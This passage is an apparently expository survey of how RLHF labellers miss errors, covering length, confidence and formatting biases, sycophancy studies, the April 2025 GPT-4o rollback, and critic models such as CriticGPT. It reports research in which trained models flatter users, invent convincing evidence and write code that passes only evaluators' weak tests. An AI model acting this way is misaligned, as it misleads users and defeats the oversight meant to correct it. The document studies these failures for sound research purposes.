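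Those comparisons may be worth less than ten human choices, because a model wrote the revisions and the method assumes that each one is an improvement. If Llama replaced "9 every day except Sunday" with "10 every day except Sunday", the Saturday time would be right and the weekday times wrong, but the method would still rank the new version higher. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some revisions may make an answer worse, for example by leaving its style inconsistent.

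The team trained several versions of Llama and had four people judge their answers to 40 prompts. It converted the judgements into Elo scores, a rating system also used in chess:

| Training data | Human-judged Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| First revision only | 1525 |
| Original against final version | 1612 |
| Step-by-step revisions, reduced to 277 comparisons | 1620 |
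| All 1,303 step-by-step revisions | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between 1634 and 1465 means that the higher-rated model should win about 73% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. The judges made only 263 comparisons, about a dozen for each pair of models. The step-by-step method probably beat ordinary comparisons, but it isn't clear by how much. The last three rows differ by well under the margin of uncertainty, so there is little evidence that the intermediate steps added much beyond the final rewrite.

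The larger number of comparisons does not explain the result, since the version trained on only 277 comparisons scored nearly as well. An automatic judge also favoured the step-by-step method, by 1629 to 1376. But both sets of scores measure which answers the judges preferred, so they do not show whether the model made fewer subtle errors. The team did not test larger models. Training with standard DPO on comparisons between such similar texts could also fail badly.

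All four labellers marked the same 100 items so that the team could measure agreement. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but hardly at all on the exact passages to mark or the reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this does not mean the labellers disagreed, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault, and one labeller might fully accept a criticism that another had made. This is reasonable, but it also means that unmarked text may contain errors that the labeller missed, or noticed but left unmarked in favour of something else.

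### Complaints in users' replies

Users often flag errors without meaning to, when they repeat a request the model misunderstood or tell it to undo something. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team collected conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model read each reply from an engineer and rated the assistant's previous round of work as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when the reply was unclear. It separately recorded whether a complaint seemed fair.

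The process produced 535,737 marks without any extra work from the engineers. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the marks were negative and 3.5% were positive. The team trained a model to make the approved rounds more likely and the criticised ones less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, this model solved 59.8% of tasks, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, which ignored the marks, solved 54.2%.

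These marks are much coarser than highlighted words, since one round can include many changes to the code. They also depend on the engineer noticing the fault. If a bug appears only in rare cases, the engineer may miss it and thank the assistant, which gives the faulty work a positive mark.

### Checking the clinic's hours

The phrase "9 every day except Sunday" is easy to accept because it is mostly right. It makes a claim about each day of the week, and six of the seven are correct. A labeller who checks the claims separately is more likely to find the other one:

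1. **Read the source first.** The clinic opens at 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays, and it is closed on Sundays.
2. **Split the answer into claims.** B claims that the clinic opens at 9 on weekdays, opens at 9 on Saturdays and is closed on Sundays.
3. **Check each claim and ignore the tone.** The weekday and Sunday claims match the note, but the Saturday claim does not.
4. **Look for omissions.** Go back through the source and check that the answer includes everything the user needs. B mentions every day, so nothing is missing.
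5. **Flag the error and give the evidence.** Mark "9 every day" as false and quote "10 on Saturdays" from the note.
6. **Compare the answers last.** By then, the labeller knows about the error and can weigh it against B's friendlier tone.

Much of this comes from existing practice. When Glaese and colleagues checked Sparrow's accuracy themselves, they rated the claims before looking at the evidence Sparrow had supplied. Wu and colleagues had their labellers mark short passages and cite the source. Neither study measured how many extra errors these practices catch.

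### Errors a labeller cannot verify

If the labeller doesn't have the clinic's note, B's hours look as plausible as A's, so the labeller would have no reason to tick a box, highlight the time or criticise it. The same is true of the wrong date in the chemist's biography.

A source helps only if it is right. If the clinic has changed its Saturday hours since someone wrote the note, answer A summarises the note correctly but still misleads the patient. Sparrow's labellers judged 78% of its answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. Glaese and colleagues caution that such answers are not necessarily true, and that labellers often lacked the knowledge to judge the evidence. Sparrow could often find convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice that its rules forbade.

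Other errors involve no false words that a labeller could highlight. For example, an answer about two medicines may fail to mention that they interact, and a labeller has to know about the interaction to notice the omission. False premises and undeserved praise are just as hard to flag without knowing the subject.

Labellers can at least record that they could not check something. Wu and colleagues had labellers mark facts that the passages contradicted separately from facts the passages did not mention, but then combined the two labels for training. The reward model therefore learned to penalise true statements missing from the passages just as it penalised false ones. A developer that keeps the labels separate can send the unverified claims to an expert, or have a critic model look for faults in them, before deciding whether to lower the answer's reward.

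## What the model learns when labellers miss an error

If labellers miss an error and the faulty answer wins its comparison, the reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever made that answer attractive, such as answer B's friendly tone in the clinic example. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy write friendly answers more often, including some whose tone distracts from a mistake.

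When people don't check the content of an answer, they judge it by cues such as tone. These cues are often useful, since a longer answer may well contain more information and a confident writer may well know the subject. But a model can usually add a greeting or a list more easily than it can get a fact right.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Independent slips tend to cancel out when a developer pools many labels, but mistakes that come from a cue all point the same way.

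Suppose a developer takes a majority vote on answers A and B, and the labellers judge independently. The table gives the chance that the wrong answer wins:

| Share of labellers who miss the error | One labeller | Vote of five | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |

Extra labels help while most people notice the error and do harm once most people miss it.

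A reward model can also learn to favour a friendly tone when most labellers are careful. If they use tone only to decide between equally accurate answers, the answers they prefer will still be friendlier on average. A reward model that recognises greetings easily but is bad at checking opening hours will then rely on the greetings.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. One of their three datasets was WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Training with PPO on a reward model built from these comparisons raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. They then compared the rewards for answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of it came from longer answers.

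The remaining share was higher on the other two datasets, at 27% for general conversation and 53% for technical questions. The preferences in those datasets came from automatically generated pairs and website upvotes, so WebGPT is the best evidence of the three about labellers.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Automatic judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, so extra length alone doesn't explain the preference. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptively.

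The reward model relied on little besides length. Its accuracy on the WebGPT comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the team balanced the training data by length. This was a small model from 2023, and the best later ones separate accuracy from style much better.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for seven kinds of error and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

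| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

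Each of the researchers' percentages rests on about 60 answers or fewer, so the true error rates of the three styles are uncertain, though chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Some crowdworkers may have noticed errors that the table doesn't show, because the team combined several people's flags by majority, which would have removed a correct flag raised by only one person. The crowdworkers were paid 60 pence per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

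A separate group rated overall quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may simply sound more confident, but a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score confident answers higher. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

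### Formatting

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 of these comparisons and found that the preferred answers more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. This could be because better models use more formatting, so the team also ran a controlled test.

Researchers took about 72,000 comparisons, removed those with bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added comparisons in which a formatted answer beat an otherwise identical plain one. Adding about 500 examples with lists, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of examples with bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

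The added pairs probably had such a large effect because their answers differed only in formatting. Zhang and colleagues made the biased pairs themselves, so the experiment shows how easily a reward model picks up a cue, but not how often real labellers introduce one. When they used these reward models to choose data for DPO, the policy wrote more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model trained without formatted examples.

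A reward model may also rely on a cue more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and reward models judged answers altered in several ways, such as being made longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon. The reward models differed from human preferences by more than 50% on vagueness and jargon, but by about 15% on structured formatting. Some of the bias in a finished model may therefore come from the reward model's own errors.

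### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then used those qualities to predict the labellers' choices, and was right about 71% of the time on new comparisons, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

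Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer labellers preferred, although no single quality changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. Labellers were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

The same team then tested cases where being truthful conflicts with agreeing with the user. In each case, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed as persuasively as possible. The team used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

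Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held these beliefs, so they had no personal reason to want agreement, and they probably couldn't tell which answer was true. Labellers can therefore reward sycophancy without enjoying flattery, by missing a factual error that matches what the user said.

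Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or needs advice they won't like. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these cases in a study at Meta. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

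| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The Anthropic workers who produced the HH-RLHF dataset mainly rewarded agreement when the user was right. Chatbot Arena's users rewarded agreement most when the user's moral claim was wrong. In such cases, the labellers for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, slightly preferred disagreement. A language model classified the moral claims as right or wrong, and people could reasonably dispute some of those classifications.

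These results weaken the idea that people simply like agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users are right in most of the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly without learning to check whether the user is right.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model will make a policy more sycophantic. Consider a prompt in which the user has made a mistake, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let M be the average of exp(r ÷ β), the ideal policy's multiplier, over the agreeing answers, and N its average over the correcting ones. Then:

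new share that agrees = p × M ÷ (p × M + (1 − p) × N)

Training increases agreement with the user's mistake if M is larger than N and reduces it if M is smaller. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the mistake and all of them score 0.405 higher than the corrections. At β = 0.5, M is 2.25 times N, and the share rises to 36%. If only 1% agree at the start, the same scores raise the share to 2.2%. Training is therefore less likely to make a model agree with the mistake if the model already corrects the user in nearly all its answers, although a much lower β could still have that effect.

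A few very persuasive answers can affect training more than the average score does. Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user and half correct them. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is very persuasive and scores 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, and training at β = 2 lowers their share from 50% to 45%. At β = 1 their share is 52%, and at β = 0.5 it is 85%. A developer who tested the reward model only with light training, at β = 2, would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy.

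Labellers who notice errors can prevent this. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer in each of three pairs, but only 10% do in a fourth pair, where the error is obvious. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the agreeing answer scores 0.405 higher than the correction in each of the first three pairs and 2.197 lower in the fourth. On average, it scores about 0.25 lower than the correction, even though most labellers preferred it in three of the four pairs.

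Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made the model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others. Whether a reward model encourages sycophancy can therefore depend on the question.

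Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that reward models will be more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, because those people may share the mistake in the prompt. Writing the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's workers and Chatbot Arena's users both judged answers to their own messages, yet the gap for invalid moral claims was 3.4 points in one dataset and 23.4 in the other.

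The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with the constant gap of 0.405, a penalty of 0.405 would stop training from increasing agreement. The developer would first need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, which is much of what the labellers were failing to do.

### Do errors become harder to catch?

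*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. The model attempted programming problems and answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. For both tasks, the researchers already had a reliable way to tell which answers were correct.

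The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the passages and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned bonuses for correct judgements. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

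The team trained the passage model in two ways, using a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

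| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved more of them. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers were.

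When defending a wrong answer, the trained passage model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' tests. In one example, its program failed about three-quarters of the full set of tests but passed every test the student wrote.

Training rewards wrong answers that look right more than wrong answers that look wrong, so a model can keep giving convincing wrong answers without any intention to deceive.

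The evaluators spent as long or slightly longer on the trained models' answers, so they hadn't become careless. When the team instead rewarded models for actually correct answers, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limit is the main weakness of the setup. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so a person would have to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. The readers had to rely on the model's argument, which training had improved. Labellers with enough time might have caught many more errors. But the task-specific reward model learned from people who had worked without a time limit, and the policy trained with it still became more misleading to hurried readers.

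The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed, and a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will predictably learn to pass simple tests. However, the reward's correlation with the students' judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation among the students' own judgements. Wen and colleagues tested only two tasks, using models with 7 billion parameters. Their study shows that ordinary RLHF can make errors harder to catch, but not how often this happens in current products.

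### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in a product that, by its own count, 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI says in its longer account that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

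Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company went ahead with the launch because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

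The trial with users was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had just been added to the reward. If users like flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour it.

Two days after the release, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. Restoring the earlier version took about a day. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

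The explanation comes only from OpenAI, which gave it a week after the release and called it an early assessment. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Judging after the consequences

OpenAI's first account said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), a post on its community forum. Someone who rates advice as soon as they read it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge.

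In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. If the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it, a chatbot that falsely says one does may get a good rating at the end of the conversation. Under the new method, a language model simulates the purchase and reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs before the chatbot is rated. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims to work out the result, so exaggerating doesn't improve the rating.

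The researchers trained one model on immediate judgements and another on judgements made after the simulated outcome. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two:

| Measure | Immediate judgements | Judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
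| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. People were almost equally satisfied with both models at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second.

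The participants were human, but the training judgements came from a language model standing in for customers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human labellers would give better feedback after reading simulated outcomes. Shopping is also an easy case, because questions such as whether a television has 8K resolution have a clear answer.

In the clinic example, a labeller might read that a patient arrived at 9 on Saturday and found the door locked. This would expose B's error at once, but only if the simulator had processed the clinic's note correctly. If the simulator had made the same mistake as B, the patient would find the clinic open, and the labeller would be even more confident in the wrong answer.

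### Other causes, and what instructions can fix

Human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The table shows their sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
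| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. On the advice test, supervised fine-tuning generally produced the largest increase. For OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most after preference training, during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

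Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and some forms of it increased as training continued. They argued that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it.

Labellers may still be partly responsible for the sycophancy in the three open models. Other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already gone through preference training, so they may have passed on sycophancy that began with human judgements. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They also found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data were somewhat more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

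Replacing people with automated judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose criteria stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, which the team picked because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played those values down. Information supplied after training can have a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

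Clearer instructions can reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's reward model, it selected less sycophantic answers without any retraining. People may respond similarly. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers who had checked for named errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Part of that difference may arise because the same people made both judgements. Still, the result is a reason to name sycophancy in labelling guidelines, as OpenAI now does for Project Lily.

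However, labellers can miss a fault even when it is named for them. The crowdworkers who found factual errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers had a box for factual errors and instructions to look things up.

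## Using AI to help labellers find errors

Labellers often miss an error because nothing on the screen draws their attention to it. A critic model, which points out faults in another model's answer, can show them where to look. In the clinic example, it could put the words "9 every day" from answer B beside "10 on Saturdays" from the note, and even the hurried labeller would probably notice the conflict. But a critic can be wrong, and a labeller who trusts it may make a mistake they would have avoided alone.

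### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested this kind of help on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to read a question and an answer and comment on the answer's faults. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, much as labellers do when they mark faulty text.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", so it would also accept "/safedir_private/passwords.txt", which is in a different folder. The function works on most files, and it would pass if a labeller tested it with one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder. CriticGPT flagged this weakness, as well as the risk that an attacker could use a symbolic link, a file that redirects to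 another location.

To train the critic, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find, though OpenAI did not enforce it strictly.

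The same contractors then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They also rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it left out any serious problem, and whether it contained made-up or trivial complaints. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used PPO to train the critic, as it had for InstructGPT.

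Planting bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because the contractor knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Ordinary code may have no serious fault to find, and a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint about it is correct. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automatic tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better.

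### More bugs found, and more invented

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult reference manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked the specialist knowledge they needed, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

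Contractors who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On mistakes ChatGPT made on its own, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The results on planted bugs probably overstate how well CriticGPT performs, since most of its training data contained bugs of this kind.

CriticGPT also invented faults and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false one. To control this, OpenAI had the critic generate 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest total:

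total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while a second scores 0.2 and criticises five. A bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the first ahead, 1.2 to 0.7, but a bonus of 0.5 puts the second ahead, 2.7 to 2.0. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus would help labellers most.

In human-AI teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing false complaints.

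### Why 24% and 6% are hard to compare

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a reviewer reread the answer with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeller gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

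The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had already raised a problem, so it doesn't show that critiques made people four times better at finding errors. Suppose there were 10,000 "flawless" answers and the critic raised a problem in a quarter of them. Reviewers would lower the ratings of 24% of those 2,500 answers, or 600. A second labeller who checked all 10,000 without help would also find 600, so the critic would have saved a lot of reading without uncovering any more errors. If it had raised a problem in half the answers, reviewers would have found 1,200.

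The reviewers had also just read an argument that the answer was faulty, and some may have accepted it even if it was wrong. A fairer test would give the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one with critiques and one without, and compare their judgements with independently verified errors.

OpenAI did not test whether better labels led to a better model, because it would have had to pay for separate rounds of RLHF with and without critiques. The team assumed that catching more bugs would help, but acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases that could cancel some of the benefit.

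### Planting errors to test labellers

A developer can also measure how well its labellers work by planting errors. It could take correct answers, change one detail in each, such as a clinic's opening time, and mix them in with the ordinary tasks. Unlike an agreement rate, this would reveal errors that every labeller misses.

As with repeated comparisons, 20 planted errors would give only a rough estimate for one labeller, but testing a whole team would give a more precise one.

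Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than a model's own. In OpenAI's data, people found the planted bugs harder to catch than the model's own bugs. But the data included only those model bugs that a labeller had already caught, so it left out the ones everybody had missed.

### AI feedback and Constitutional AI

A person makes the final judgement when using a critic, but with AI feedback a model makes the judgement and the developer trains on it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used this approach at Anthropic to train a model to be harmless without human labels about harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). People supplied about ten written principles and a few worked examples.

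The process started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers asked the model what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against doing so. The researchers repeated the critique and rewrite with principles chosen at random, then fine-tuned a model on the final answers.

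In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. AI feedback therefore replaced only the human labels about harm.

In Anthropic's earlier project, workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model had learned to avoid controversial questions altogether. The researchers wanted the new model to explain its objections instead. A short list of principles is also much easier to read than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect is hard to summarise.

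Crowdworkers rated the new model as less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm, at a given level of helpfulness. However, Anthropic told them to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The workers who labelled the older data had rewarded evasiveness, so part of the improvement may come from a change in what Anthropic asked for.

### Written criteria today

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains Anthropic's current principles and describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Anthropic uses the document to create training data and to rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

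Rubrics apply the same idea to individual prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used checklists as the reward for training models on medicine and science, which worked significantly better than having a judge score each answer on a simple numerical scale. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks that look only at the final result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final result is correct.

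*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on most of a set of 402 prompts, which had an average of about seven expert-checked criteria each. A Gemini model checked the answers against the criteria for about $12 in total. The trained model improved most in style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts. The experts had already named the faults to look for, so labellers overlooking faults can't explain all the remaining failures.

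### How Skywork's labels were checked

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, which produced the reward model that did so well at separating accuracy from style, used people to guide AI judges. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked a small set of comparisons. Language models then labelled a much larger set, using up to eight similar human-checked comparisons as examples for each new one. The team also looked for comparisons resembling those the current reward model got wrong, so that the new labels would cover the model's weak points.

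Each human label cost between 10 and 70 cents, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, the nine-month project would have produced roughly 100,000 labels, while the final training set contained 26 million comparisons.

To test the method, *Skywork-Reward-V2* measured how often different ways of labelling matched the verified human labels:

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
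|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The best AI-assisted method matched the verified labels more often than people working alone did. But the comparison is partly circular, because the annotators had used AI to make those labels. Detailed rules allowed them to ask leading language models for help, and for many objective questions a model had checked each answer before they began. Several of the same models later served as judges. If a model misled an annotator, a judge that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct and a person who avoided it as wrong.

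The similar examples also came from the verified set, which the team used for the test. They had removed exact duplicates, but the label on a closely related comparison could still give a strong hint. The 93% therefore measures how well the method reproduces Skywork's labels, and its accuracy could be lower.

The other results are harder to explain this way. AI models working alone did worse than people without AI tools, even though the test favoured AI. The researchers also trained reward models on the same starting data plus data selected by different methods, then compared them on outside tests. Data selected by AI alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while data selected by people raised it by 2.3.

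In another comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. They improved it by 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and language models as well. The same annotators labelled a different set of comparisons each time, and reward models trained on those sets before this labelling had differed by at most 0.6 points. A difference of that size could account for most of the gap between 0.4 and 1.1, but for much less of the increase to 3.2. The gains were measured on public tests, some of which contain wrong labels. They also come from the first round of the process and from AI judges that are now old.

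### When people follow bad advice

People over-rely on AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they ignore correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that appropriate reliance requires avoiding both. With AI help, labellers can become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching the AI's mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a labeller given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of involving a person.

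Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help on a realistic fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and had an AI fact-checker search the web and rate each one. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online.

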